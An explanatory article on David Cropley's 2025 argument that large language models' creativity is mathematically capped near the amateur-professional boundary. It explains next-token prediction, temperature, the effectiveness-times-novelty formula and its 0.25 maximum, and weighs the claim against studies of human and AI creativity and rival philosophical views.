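# David Cropley's claim that AI creativity is capped below the professional human level

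## What the study claims and the ideas it rests on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write stories, poems and advertising copy, and researchers disagree about how creative that writing is or could become. In November 2025 David Cropley, an Australian professor of engineering innovation, argued that the way these models work mathematically limits their creativity to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. He places that limit at the boundary between amateur and professional human work.

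Cropley is the sole author of *"The Cat Sat on the …?" Why Generative AI Has Limited Creativity*. The *Journal of Creative Behavior* published it on 11 November 2025, according to Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* The University of South Australia (2025), then Cropley's employer, announced it on 21 November as the first formal calculation of AI creativity from the models' internal mechanics. On 24 November, Dolan (2025) described it in detail in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, on the psychology news site PsyPost. General news outlets covered it into 2026, with headlines such as NDTV's *Generative AI Produces Only Average-Level Creative Work*. Cropley's article is separate from the study of human and machine creativity that *Scientific Reports* published on 21 January 2026 and SciTechDaily covered.

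Cropley's claim is about the best a model can do, so it is much stronger than a complaint that chatbots usually write dull prose. In the university's announcement, he granted that talented people only occasionally produce work of real originality and quality, but said of language models, "An LLM never will." He said the limit holds "under current design principles" and that a new architecture able to generate ideas "not tied to past statistical patterns" might escape it. Dolan reports that the analysis considers a model's output without human editing and does not cover every way of prompting a model.

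Cropley came to creativity research from engineering. He served four years in Britain's Royal Navy, joined the South Australian Institute of Technology in 1990 and completed a doctorate in measurement systems engineering in 1997, according to Celebrity Speakers' *David Cropley*. He became a full professor in 2018, by the dates in The Conversation's *David Cropley*, and now holds the same title at Adelaide University. Much of his research is about how to score creative work. The publication list in Adelaide University's *David Cropley* includes a 2012 article with the psychologist James Kaufman on how non-experts use the Creative Solution Diagnosis Scale, a rating scale for products. In 2013 he published an article with Kaufman and others on how much expertise a judge of creative work needs, and in 2022 he and Rebecca Marrone published a method for scoring creativity in drawings with a neural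 network. His earlier work on chatbots includes a 2023 article on ChatGPT's performance on a psychologists' creativity test and a 2025 article, with three colleagues, on whether ChatGPT makes people more creative. The new article applies his work on measuring creative products to a mechanism from computer science.

### How a language model writes

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short common word such as "mat" is usually one token, while a long or rare word is split into several. Given the text so far, the model calculates the chance that each token in its vocabulary comes next, called the next-token probability. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. The same process produces a limerick or a novel chapter, with more repetitions for the chapter.

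The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and gradually adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Each probability depends on all the preceding text. After "The cat sat on the", "mat" is likely and "wrench" very unlikely, but "wrench" would be more likely if the story had begun in a toolshed.

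The example below uses the phrase in Cropley's title. Its probabilities are invented, and it assumes a model with a vocabulary of five tokens, while real models have tens of thousands.

| Next token after "The cat sat on the" (invented figures) | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.731 | 0.500 | 0.350 |
| sofa | 0.183 | 0.250 | 0.248 |
| floor | 0.066 | 0.150 | 0.192 |
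| roof | 0.019 | 0.080 | 0.140 |
| wrench | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.070 |

The column for temperature 1 shows the probabilities as the model calculates them. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the cat sits on the mat every time. With sampling, the software instead draws a token at random, with each token's chance equal to its probability. Over a hundred runs, the cat would sit on the mat about fifty times, on the roof about eight times and on the wrench about twice.

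Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less random. To apply a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then divides by the total, so that the new figures again add up to 1:

new probability of a token = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. The probability of "mat" becomes 0.5 squared (0.25) divided by the sum of all five squares (0.3418), or 0.731. At a temperature of 2, the rule takes square roots instead, which makes the unlikely tokens more likely. "Mat" is 25 times as likely as "wrench" at temperature 1, 625 times as likely at 0.5, and only 5 times as likely at 2. The tokens stay in the same order at every temperature, and sampling turns into greedy decoding as the temperature falls towards zero. Tim Sandle of *Digital Journal* describes low temperatures as producing safer, more conventional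 text, and high temperatures as producing text that is more varied and harder to predict.

Dolan calls this mechanism "transparent and deterministic". That is true of the probabilities, which are always the same for the same text, and of greedy decoding. Sampling introduces chance, so the same prompt can lead to many different texts. According to Dolan, Cropley's analysis assumes greedy decoding or simple sampling, and the effect of other temperature settings is a question for later research.

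Chatbots also go through further training, which changes the probabilities. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train ChatGPT and its early rivals. Developers first fine-tune the model on answers that people have written. They then collect human rankings of alternative answers and use them to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted scores. A token's probability then reflects what the raters liked as well as what was common in the original text. If raters preferred plain sentences, the probability of "mat" in the invented table might rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Franceschelli and Musolesi report that such training tends to make a model's text less diverse, but that it could in principle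 lead to surprising text instead. The probabilities therefore depend partly on what developers choose to reward.

### The standard definition of creativity

Cropley uses the most common definition of creativity in psychology. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger gave it its usual wording in a 2012 article: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness" (quoted in Abraham, 2023, *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*). Abraham traces the idea to the psychologist Morris Stein, who in 1953 described a creative work as a novel one that people accept as "tenable or useful or satisfying". Other writers say "new" or "unusual" instead of original, and "useful", "valuable" or "appropriate" instead of effective.

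Creative work must be both original and suited to its task. *Fundamentals of Creativity* (2013), an ASCD article for teachers, illustrates this with two entries for a school science fair. One student repeats a class experiment on the acidity of soft drinks. The project meets every requirement of the fair but contains no idea of the student's own, so it is not creative. Another student performs a dance about mitosis, the division of cells. The dance is original, but it lacks the hypothesis and evidence that a science fair project needs, so it is not creative either.

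The dance might do very well at a school arts evening, because effectiveness depends on the purpose a product serves. In the arts, people often disagree about what that purpose is. Abraham collects several such objections. Robert Weisberg would drop value from the definition because judgments of value shift over history, and judgments of creativity would shift with them. Anthony Brandt points out that even expert judges of art disagree and change their minds. Abraham would keep two criteria but replace "useful" with "satisfying". Originality has drawn fewer objections, though hardly anyone wants it to be the only criterion, since a random or deluded answer can be very unusual.

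The standard definition is also purely qualitative. It has two requirements but no method for measuring them or combining the measurements into a score. Kim and Runco (2026) write in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that researchers still have no widely accepted formula. Runco is one of the two people who gave the definition its present form. Anyone who wants a number, as Cropley did, has to add assumptions, so a reader can accept the definition and still reject the number.

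### The Four C model

The definition leaves another matter open, namely how good and how new a product has to be, and in whose eyes. A child's discovery and a Nobel laureate's may both be new to the person who makes them. In 2009 James Kaufman, Cropley's frequent co-author, and Ronald Beghetto proposed the Four C model, which sorts creativity into four levels. The ASCD article, which presents the model from the inside, follows science fiction writing up through all four:

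- Mini-c is personal creativity. A pupil enters a school contest with a story built on his own ideas. It means something to him, and the judges find it ordinary.
- Little-c is everyday creativity. Another pupil's story wins first prize in the same contest, though it is not good enough for a science fiction magazine.
- Pro-c is professional or expert creativity, the level of an author whose science fiction reaches publication.
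- Big-C is historic creativity. Mary Shelley is an example.

According to the article, moving from little-c to Pro-c takes years of deliberate practice, and few children will ever do it. Abraham adds that at the lowest level it is enough for creators to feel they have done something new, but other people's opinions matter more at each higher level.

Dolan reports that Cropley's ceiling falls between little-c and Pro-c. In the science fiction example, that is between the best story in the school and the first one a magazine would print. In the university's announcement, Cropley instead says that AI is "capped at the level of an average human". These descriptions are hard to treat as equivalent, because little-c is a wide band and a prizewinning amateur near the top of it is well above average. An AI at the average would outdo only about half of the people who write for pleasure, but one at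 the boundary would outdo most of them. The levels describe achievement, so matching them to a score between 0 and 1 takes a further step that Cropley's model does not include.

### Judging the product and judging the process

People call a person, a process or a product "creative", as Scientific American's *The Philosophy of Creativity* points out, and an answer about one need not settle the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise has separate questions for each. One can ask whether being new is enough to make a painting or a theory creative, and whether the process behind it was conscious, or whether that process expressed the creator's agency.

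Abraham quotes an example from Stein in which the process may be creative although the product is not. A child who fixes the bell on his tricycle for the first time may go through the same stages of thought as a genius at work, but the result is only a bell that rings as it did before. With language models, the worry is usually the opposite. A reader might find a poem original and well made, and still doubt that the process that produced it was creative.

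Cropley chose to judge AI's creativity by what it produces. According to Dolan, he did so because the personal and social influences on human creativity have no counterpart in a machine. AI has no personality traits and does not experience a workplace culture. One advantage of this choice is that he does not have to show that models lack consciousness, intention or feeling, and a critic cannot answer him by arguing that they have them. When Cropley said that "generating something is not the same as being creative", he meant that the thing generated must also be new, original and effective.

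Cropley's claim is about products, but his evidence comes from the process that makes them. He reasoned from next-token prediction, the step by which a model picks each word, to the quality of what the model can write, rather than asking judges to rate stories written by language models. Kim and Runco warn against confusing a formula for the qualities of a product with an account of the thinking that produced it. Inferring a limit on products from how they are made can be sound, as when an engineer works out a car's top speed from its engine and gearing. But it requires a reliable link between the mechanism and the result, and Cropley has to link the probability of a single token to the originality and effectiveness of a finished piece of work.

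## Cropley's argument for a ceiling, step by step

Cropley starts from a formula for creativity, adds a claim about how language models choose words, and calculates the highest score the two allow. He then compares that score with human performance. The steps below come from Dolan's report and the University of South Australia's announcement, not from the journal article. The algebra follows Dolan's description of the formula, which he gives in words.

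### Creativity as effectiveness times novelty

Cropley turns the two requirements of the standard definition into scores from 0 to 1. Effectiveness (E) is how well a product fits its purpose, and novelty (N) is how unexpected it is. The creativity score (C) is one multiplied by the other:

C = E × N

Because Cropley multiplies effectiveness by novelty, a product needs both to score well. The copied soft-drink experiment at the science fair might have an effectiveness of 0.9 and a novelty of 0, and the dance about mitosis might have the reverse, so both would score 0. Averaging the two qualities would give each project 0.45, although neither is creative.

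Other researchers have also multiplied the two qualities. In *Large Language Models show both individual and collective creativity comparable to humans*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) asked people and models for ways to keep warm on a desert island and ways to pick fruit from a tall tree there. Judges rated each idea from 1 to 5 for novelty and for usefulness, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings to measure its creativity.

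The formula alone allows scores above 0.25, and the limit on language models comes from the next step. A product that scores 0.6 on both novelty and effectiveness has a creativity score of 0.36, and one that scores 0.9 on both has 0.81. Dolan reports that, on Cropley's account, human creators can combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness, which would bring the best of them close to 1.

### Why a model's fitting words are expected ones

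A word that makes sense in a given place has usually appeared in similar places in the training text, so the model gives it a high probability, and it gives a low probability to words that make no sense there. To write effectively, the model therefore has to choose likely words. But readers expect those words, so as the probability of the chosen word goes up, effectiveness rises and novelty falls.

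Dolan illustrates this with the sentence in Cropley's title. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is grammatical and sensible, so it is highly effective. It is also the most likely ending and therefore the least novel. "Red wrench" and "growling cloud" would surprise almost anyone but would probably be nonsense.

Each of these odd endings takes at least two tokens to write. "Red" is not a strange word after "the", since a red cushion would be an ordinary place for a cat. The strangeness comes with "wrench", which is unlikely even after "red". "Growling" is strange at once, because cats seldom sit on things that growl. To reach either phrase, the software has to pass over many words that would have made a sensible sentence. (A longer story might make a growling cloud fit perfectly well, which is a separate objection.)

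People also find that familiar words usually fit and strange ones usually do not. The argument therefore limits models and not people only if people can recognise a fitting word by something other than its familiarity. A novelist might choose an unlikely word because she remembers how a particular cat behaved, or because the word prepares for something in the last chapter. According to Dolan, Cropley's trade-off applies within the "closed system" of a language model. Read most favourably, that phrase means that a model has only its probabilities to guide its choice, and a low probability does not distinguish an inspired word from a senseless one.

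The ratings that Sun and colleagues collected show a similar trade-off in whole ideas. The correlation between novelty and usefulness in the models' ideas was -0.43 on the task about keeping warm and -0.81 on the task about fruit. A correlation of -1 would mean that usefulness fell in exact proportion as novelty rose, and 0 would mean no such relationship. For people's ideas about fruit, the correlation was -0.44. Later ideas in both the models' and people's lists also tended to be more novel and less useful. This supports Cropley's claim that models face a trade-off, but people faced one too, and neither group's trade-off was as strict as the one he assumes.

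### Where the figure of 0.25 comes from

Cropley treats the trade-off as a straight line. A completely effective choice has no novelty, a completely novel one has no effectiveness, and every gain in one quality costs the same amount of the other:

N = 1 - E

Putting this into the formula for creativity leaves only one variable:

C = E × (1 - E) = E - E²

The same expression can take another form, which makes the maximum easy to see:

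C = 0.25 - (E - 0.5)²

A square is never negative, so C is at most 0.25. It reaches 0.25 only when E is 0.5, which makes N 0.5 as well. Calculus gives the same maximum, because the slope of the curve, 1 - 2E, is zero at E = 0.5.

| Effectiveness (E) | Novelty (N = 1 - E) | Creativity score (C = E × N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

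A model that writes very predictably can raise its creativity score by taking some risks. Lowering effectiveness from 0.9 to 0.7 more than doubles the score, and lowering it again to 0.5 adds a little more. Below 0.5 the score falls, and at 0.1 it is the same as at 0.9.

The scores below for the cat example are invented, because neither Dolan nor the university explains how to convert a word's probability into an effectiveness score. If "mat" has an effectiveness of 0.9, its creativity score is 0.09. If "growling cloud" has an effectiveness of 0.02, its creativity score is about 0.02, despite a novelty of 0.98. A moderately surprising ending, such as "roof", might have an effectiveness of 0.5 and a creativity score of 0.25, which is the highest possible.

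Mixing safe and surprising words does not get a text past the ceiling either. If half the words had an effectiveness of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, every word would still score 0.09. An average cannot be above 0.25 if none of the scores in it are. Dolan suggests that future research may find that temperature settings allow "slight fluctuations" in the ceiling. Under the current formula they could not, because changing the temperature only makes different points on the same curve more likely.

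Sun and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at five temperatures from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5's answers were somewhat more creative at 1 than at 0, while GPT-4's followed no clear pattern. Both models gave more varied answers at higher temperatures. The researchers concluded that temperature is better understood as a diversity setting than a creativity setting. That agrees with Cropley's view that more randomness does not lead to better work, though a test of two models cannot establish a maximum for AI creativity.

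### From 0.25 to the edge of professional work

Dolan reports that Cropley interpreted the score of 0.25 by comparing it with established data on human creative performance, and that he matched it to the boundary between little-c and Pro-c in the Four C model.

People are not bound by N = 1 - E, so they can reach 0.25 in several ways. A flawless story with little new in it might score 1 for effectiveness and 0.25 for novelty. A rougher, more surprising story might score 0.5 on both. On Cropley's account, both would be at the boundary between amateur and professional work. The algebra would give the same maximum if professional work began at 0.15 or 0.4, so the boundary's placement depends on the human data, which Dolan does not identify.

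In the university's announcement, Cropley says both that models are capped at the average human level and that they can "never reach professional or expert standards". Together, these statements leave open whether a model could equal amateurs who are better than average but below professional standard.

### The evidence from human rankings

Cropley also cites other researchers' results, which, in Dolan's words, show that AI-generated stories and solutions "consistently rank in the 40th to 50th percentile" when compared with human work, meaning they are better than 40% to 50% of it. Dolan does not name the studies. The closest match is the one by Sun and colleagues, but neither Dolan's report nor the university's announcement confirms that Cropley used it.

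Sun and colleagues gave 13 creative tasks to 467 people in China in an admission exam for a master's degree. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study challenges belief that AI can't handle creative tasks* (2024) points out that the exam gave participants a reason to try hard, which volunteers in such studies often lack. Between April and June 2023, the researchers gave the same tasks, in Chinese, to five models. Trained judges rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them. On average, the models ranked at the 46th percentile. Claude and GPT-4 were at the 52nd, the Chinese models SparkDesk and Qwen at the 44th and 42nd, and GPT-3.5 at the 37th.

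The average fits Cropley's range, but the separate results for creative writing and problem solving do not. The models averaged only the 25th percentile in creative writing, which included stories and an advertisement. They averaged the 59th in problem solving, which included improving a bicycle and promoting an app that rewards people for saving water. They reached the 55th on the two desert island tasks. If this is the study Cropley had in mind, the figure of 40 to 50 comes from combining weak writing with fairly good problem solving.

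An average rank is also weak evidence about a maximum. Someone who usually writes ordinary stories may write an excellent one now and then, and Cropley claims that a model cannot. The top answers in the same study are more relevant. When Sun and colleagues pooled all the answers and picked the ten best for each task, including ties, models had written about a third of them. In one task, which was to write a story containing three given keywords, models had written 79% of the best stories, and most of those were by GPT-4. People wrote most of the best answers in the other writing tasks. The human participants were university graduates, not professional writers, so even the best stories could have been below Pro-c, and the results neither confirm nor contradict the ceiling.

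Other studies from the same period give a less consistent picture than Dolan's summary suggests:

- Orwig and Schacter, in *Let Me Tell You a Story*, discuss a comparison that they and two colleagues published in January 2024 in the *Journal of Creative Behavior*, where Cropley's article later appeared. The stories were five sentences long, and the models were GPT-3 and GPT-4. A table of earlier research in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) records similar creativity ratings for human and AI stories. Sun and colleagues add that the models' stories scored lower, but not significantly so. Similar averages would put a typical AI story near the middle of the human range, as Cropley's figure does.
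- Vinchon, Gironnay and Lubart (2024), in *GenAI Creativity in Narrative Tasks*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 200 stories for a French creativity test designed for children and teenagers. The average for pupils at the end of middle school is 100, with a standard deviation of 15. GPT-3.5 averaged 104 and GPT-4 averaged 109. If pupils' scores follow a bell curve, those averages are at about the 61st and 73rd percentiles, well above Cropley's range, but the comparison is with 14- and 15-year-olds.
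- Byrge, Guzik and Gilde, in *Artificial Intelligence and the creative process* (2025), entered three proposals by GPT-4o in an international problem-solving competition against 68 school teams from grades 7 to 9. The evaluators did not know that any entries came from AI. All three scored in the top 15%, and one had the highest average score overall. For effectiveness they averaged 8.8 out of 10, against 4.8 for the pupils. For "creative strength" they averaged 7.6 against 5.0, a difference that was not statistically significant with so few entries.

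The competition is the clearest exception to the claim that AI solutions consistently rank in the 40th to 50th percentile, although three entries are a small sample and schoolchildren are an easy standard to beat. However, GPT-4o's lead was larger and more certain in effectiveness than in creative strength. This is consistent with Cropley's argument, which implies that a model is better at fitting the task than at surprising the judges.

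All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Cropley's formula has no term for a model's size or training, so the ceiling should apply to later models too. Sun and colleagues expected later models to score higher, as GPT-4 had scored higher than GPT-3.5. Scores can rise and still stay below a ceiling, so the best test of Cropley's claim is to compare newer models with professionals.

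### Why people are impressed, and what Cropley recommends

Cropley's explanation for why many people admire AI writing, even if it is no better than average, is that about 60% of people are below average in creative performance. This is possible because a few very high scores pull the average up. Suppose ten writers score 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6 and 9. Their average is 4, and six of them score below it. A model that scored 4 would write better than those six, so they would have reason to be impressed. The writers who scored 6 and 9 would see its weaknesses.

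By the same reasoning, a model at the level of the average human would be at about the 60th percentile, not the 50th. That is higher than the ranks Cropley cites, which fits his argument if the average is the best a model can do and its usual work is worse. Cropley assumes the ceiling when he explains AI's popularity, so that explanation is not evidence for the ceiling. But it does imply that skilled writers should rate AI writing lower than other readers do, which researchers can test.

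Cropley accepts that AI can be a useful support tool, but he warns that industries that rely on it too heavily "will end up with formulaic, repetitive work". Vinchon and colleagues found such repetition in one task, where GPT-3.5 named a character Lila in 15 of its 50 stories and GPT-4 used the name Elara in 13 of its own. Some stories also closely copied well-known books, including one about a girl called Alice who meets a white rabbit and a smoking caterpillar. Sun and colleagues found that, on every task, a model's answers resembled one another more than answers from different people did. This is good evidence for Cropley's warning about repetition but weaker evidence for the ceiling, because stories can be repetitive as a group even if each one is well written.

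Cropley considers a new architecture necessary to pass the ceiling, which follows from his argument. If the limit comes from the link between a word's fitness and its probability, a larger model of the same kind would estimate the probabilities better but still have the same limit. Dolan mentions that researchers could also explore adjusting reinforcement learning to give novelty more weight without making the text less coherent. This would change a model's training but not its architecture, so if it worked, models could pass the ceiling without a redesign. Dolan also asks whether the limit is the same in other languages and cultures.

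### The limits of the analysis

One of three limits Dolan reports is that the analysis assumes a straight line between effectiveness and novelty, which simplifies ideas from information theory. That field usually measures surprise by the logarithm of a probability, so each halving of the probability adds the same amount of surprise. On Cropley's line, a fall in probability from 0.02 to 0.01 adds almost no novelty. Replacing the line with a curve could change the maximum creativity.

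Cropley also assumes greedy decoding or simple sampling. Under greedy decoding, the score will be well below 0.25 wherever the most likely token is highly predictable, so the ceiling is a generous estimate for a model that uses it.

Finally, the analysis covers only unaided output, since human editing or clever prompting might, in Dolan's words, "artificially enhance" the result. An editor who reads twenty drafts and prints the best one adds judgment that isn't in the model's probabilities, so a good story produced this way would not refute Cropley. But his statement that a language model "never will" produce something truly original and effective goes beyond the cases he analysed, because it makes no exception for human help. It is unclear whether he would count a program that writes many drafts, tests them automatically and keeps the best as a model working on its own.

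## Two rival views of machine creativity

Some researchers have a view of creativity that comes close to describing a program that writes many drafts, tests them and keeps the best. They think people work in much the same way, and if so, a machine could get past the amateur level. Other researchers would object to Cropley judging AI by its products at all. They think a poem by a machine without feelings or purposes is not creative, however good it is.

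Live Science collected seven reactions to Cropley's study, all from people in business, mostly marketing and consulting. Iliya Rybchin, who runs an AI consulting firm, said that people and models both recombine stored patterns, and that "the entity with the most dots wins." James Lei, chief executive of a legal platform, defined creativity as "generation plus selection against a purpose". By contrast, Alesha Brown, who founded a publishing services company, said that no model has a childhood trauma or a moral conflict that drives it to write. They offered little evidence beyond their own work, but researchers have developed both positions in more detail.

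### Creativity as recombination and selection

The idea that new things are new arrangements of old ones is much older than language models. *The Variance Paradox* (2025) cites Albert Einstein, who described his insights as "combinatorial play", and the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought economic progress depended on "new combinations". Most new combinations are worthless, so someone or something has to pick out the good ones. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described both steps in his theory of blind variation and selective retention. As *Human Creativity and AI* (2025) explains it, ideas first arise unpredictably, like genetic mutations, and the natural, social or mental environment then keeps the ones that work.

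If Campbell was right, learning from old text is no special handicap for a machine. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that much great human art is derivative too. Bob Dylan drew on Woody Guthrie, and Raymond Carver on Ernest Hemingway. Langland-Hassan adds that a language model stores statistical relationships between words, not texts it could cut and paste. He claims only that AI is creative in the sense that an ordinary adult can be. As evidence he presents a twelve-line poem by GPT-4, which he says isn't bad, though he concedes in a footnote that a professional poet would probably think it was. His claim is compatible with Cropley's ceiling, which also allows good amateur work.

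Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, built Campbell's two steps into a working system. They had five models propose methods for 12 scientific tasks, such as planning a spacecraft's route and predicting brain activity. They scored each proposal by multiplying three qualities:

creativity = originality × utility × non-obviousness

Originality depends on how rarely a model produces the idea. An idea that appears once in 112 proposals scores 1, and one that appears twice scores 0.85. The researchers measured utility by running each proposal's code and comparing the result with the best result any proposal achieved on that task. They had a language model rate non-obviousness, based on how far existing knowledge would have predicted the idea's success. An idea with scores of 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7 would have a creativity of 0.48. Because originality and utility are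 measured separately, a rare idea can also be very useful, which Cropley's straight line rules out.

The researchers gave the models only part of each task's description to steer them away from familiar methods. The most creative 1% of proposals then averaged 0.53, compared with 0.46 with the full description. Originality and non-obviousness clearly rose, but the utility of the most useful proposals rose only from 0.52 to 0.57, a small change relative to the uncertainty in those figures.

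Xu and colleagues trained a model to select proposals, using about 40,000 earlier proposals for the same tasks and their test results. When it discarded half of a new set, it kept 82% of the proposals in the top 5% for utility. Random selection would have kept about half of them. Models that judged the proposals without this training did worse.

The experiment shows that a machine can get better results by generating a wide range of ideas and choosing well among them, at least when a program can test them. It does not show which human level a machine can reach, because a utility of 1 means only the best result in the experiment. Selection is also harder in fiction, because nobody can test a short story by running it, so a model that writes fiction alone has to judge its own drafts.

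The evidence on how well models judge creative work is mixed. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding experiment in which AI raters inflated scores and preferred their own work, but replacing a human selector with an AI did no harm as long as a person still wrote the instructions. People do not always choose well either. Users of Artbreeder, a site for remixing images, preferred to build on simpler and less novel pictures, although the more novel ones led to more popular remixes.

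Recombination may have limits of its own. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three forms of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules, and transformational creativity changes the rules, as the first abstract painters did. Youngblood and colleagues consider machines excellent at combination, because they can draw on far more material than any person, but weakest at transformation.

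*CreativeBench* (2026), a benchmark of machine creativity, reports that Gemini 3 Pro improved at combining ideas but became slightly worse at exploring. One possible explanation is that a larger model stores more patterns to combine, but its routine solutions also become more stable. If so, storing the most patterns would not be enough for creativity.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, consider agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop and let it use tools such as a search engine. An agent can write an answer, evaluate it, then return it or try again. The researchers find this close to the creative process that the psychologist Teresa Amabile described in 1983. They conclude that agents already produce valuable, new and surprising work.

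They do not conclude that today's agents can reach any human level. They expect agents to combine and explore but not to transform, because the underlying model still picks a likely continuation of human text at each step. In their mathematical comparison, if all the known examples lie on a line, interpolation finds new points between them and extrapolation finds points further along. "Hyperpolation" would find points off the line, which they think agents cannot yet do.

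This reasoning resembles Cropley's but leads to a much higher limit. Franceschelli and Musolesi credit GPT-5.2 with deriving a new formula in theoretical physics, which they regard as closer to extrapolation. They also allow that fine-tuning could push a model away from the human patterns it has learned, and they find it plausible that future agents will reach the highest forms of creativity. However, they admit that nobody has a good test for transformation, so their limit is hard to confirm or refute. People might recognise transformation only after the event, for instance when an agent starts a new artistic style.

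### Creativity as a human process

Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish "functionalist" creativity, which people can see in products, from "ontological" creativity, which also depends on the process and the creator. Agents lack what ontological creativity requires, because they work only on tasks that come from outside, their underlying model does not keep learning from its experience, and they have no intentions or personality of their own. Under strict philosophical definitions, they write, intelligence may be enough to *do* something creative, but to *be* creative also takes sentience, the capacity to feel.

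Keith Holyoak, a cognitive psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a published poet, considers feeling central to art. In *Can AI Write Authentic Poetry?* (2022), he called himself "officially agnostic" but leaned towards no, because AI had no apparent path to inner experience. He was firmer in *Human versus artificial creativity* (2025). He argues that human creators are autonomous, in that they want to make something, choose their own goals and materials, and judge the result. Their work is authentic when it expresses their own consciousness. He quotes the neuroscientist Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". In Holyoak's view, an AI system has no emotions to communicate, so its art can only be an imitation.

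Holyoak explains this by comparing a shoe with a footprint. Anything that protects a foot in the right way is a shoe, wherever it came from, but a footprint has to come from a foot, so a perfect copy made with a tool is a fake. He thinks the origin of a work of art is likewise part of what makes it excellent. He accepts that science is different, because people would welcome a cure for cancer whether a person or a machine found it. But he raises the possibility that scientists' experiences give them insights that machines would miss.

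Mark Runco, who helped write the standard definition, rejects machine creativity more generally. He reasons that if AI can meet the definition's two requirements, the definition is too permissive. In 2023 he proposed authenticity and intentionality as the most useful additions for distinguishing human from machine creativity. He suggested calling AI's output "artificial creativity", even when it is original and effective. In *The Misleading Definition of Creativity Suggested by AI* (2025), he wrote that "pseudo-creativity" might be more accurate. He argues that AI has no self to express, has no interest of its own in a task, and does not find its own problems, since it produces hypotheses only when someone prompts it.

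The older term "pseudo-creativity" fits AI less well. In his review of *The Hard Problems of AI* (2025), Runco says that pseudo-creative work may be original but isn't effective. Critics of AI writing more often complain that it is competent but unoriginal. "Artificial creativity" avoids this problem because it describes the work's origin without implying a particular flaw.

Runco's interest in process comes partly from education. In the same review, he imagines one student who hands in a polished assignment written by a chatbot, and another who hands in rougher work based on her own thinking. A teacher who looks only at the product will give the higher grade to the wrong student. Similarly, a description of how a submarine moves through water would not help anyone learn to swim. These are good reasons to study process when teaching people or giving them credit, but weaker reasons to deny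 that the product is creative, since a plagiarised essay can still be creative even though somebody else wrote it.

Other philosophers have used examples of accidents to argue that creativity requires conscious intention. Berys Gaut imagines someone who knocks over a set of paints, which spill on to a canvas and happen to form a beautiful, original picture. Few people would call that person creative. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, agree that the spill is not creative, but disagree that the lack of conscious intention is the reason. They borrow an example from Langland-Hassan. A guitar tuned to an open chord sounds harmonious when someone strums it, and this is no accident, although the guitar has no intentions. Training tunes a neural network in a similar way.

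Pearson and colleagues add that a single success could be a fluke, so a creative system must be able to produce new and valuable work repeatedly. A person's intentions are good evidence of this ability, but a record of successes is evidence too. By this standard, a machine without consciousness could qualify as creative. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) also treats consciousness as unnecessary, but it requires the machine to take part in the continuing process through which new ideas and actions become possible, as well as produce good output.

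### Holyoak's two poems

Holyoak tested his view by comparing a poem of his own with one by GPT-5, then the current model in ChatGPT. On 14 May 2025 he watched the last episode of *The Leopard*, a Netflix series about a Sicilian prince, who says on his deathbed that he must search the ashes of his mistakes "for a few golden specks of happiness". Holyoak was 75, and his family's house had recently burned down. He had watched people in protective suits sift through the ruins of houses for anything they could save. Within minutes of watching the episode, he had decided to write a poem called "The Sifter", about an ageing mind searching through fragments of memory.

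He worked on the poem on and off for three and a half months. He was stuck for most of that time, because he liked formal verse and could not see how scattered memories would fit into it. In July, on a Swedish island, he saw sea grass swaying under the waves. It reminded him of the classical Chinese poetry he had once translated, and he thought of combining two forms. The finished poem has 18 lines. Two formal, rhymed stanzas of six lines alternate with two bare fragments of three lines, one about the sea grass and one about the gaze of his newborn son 15 years earlier.

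The next day he gave GPT-5 the prince's words and asked for an 18-line poem inspired by them. The model started writing after about 15 seconds and finished a few seconds later. Its poem has one speaker and regular rhymed couplets, and it stays close to the prompt: "Mistakes, like ashes, drift away, / Yet golden specks of joy will stay."

Holyoak showed both poems to two expert readers without naming the poems' authors. One was a senior poet, editor and critic, and the other an award-winning Youth Poet Laureate. He asked them to compare the poems and decide which was by AI. Both correctly identified GPT-5's poem and preferred Holyoak's. The younger reader found GPT-5's poem "pretty unoriginal and bland" and its form old-fashioned. The senior reader called it "a closed system of platitudes" and found more varied scenes and more self-questioning in Holyoak's. Both also noticed that his stanzas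 were more varied. Holyoak thought GPT-5's poem had no literary merit, though he called its coherent, rhymed verse a remarkable achievement.

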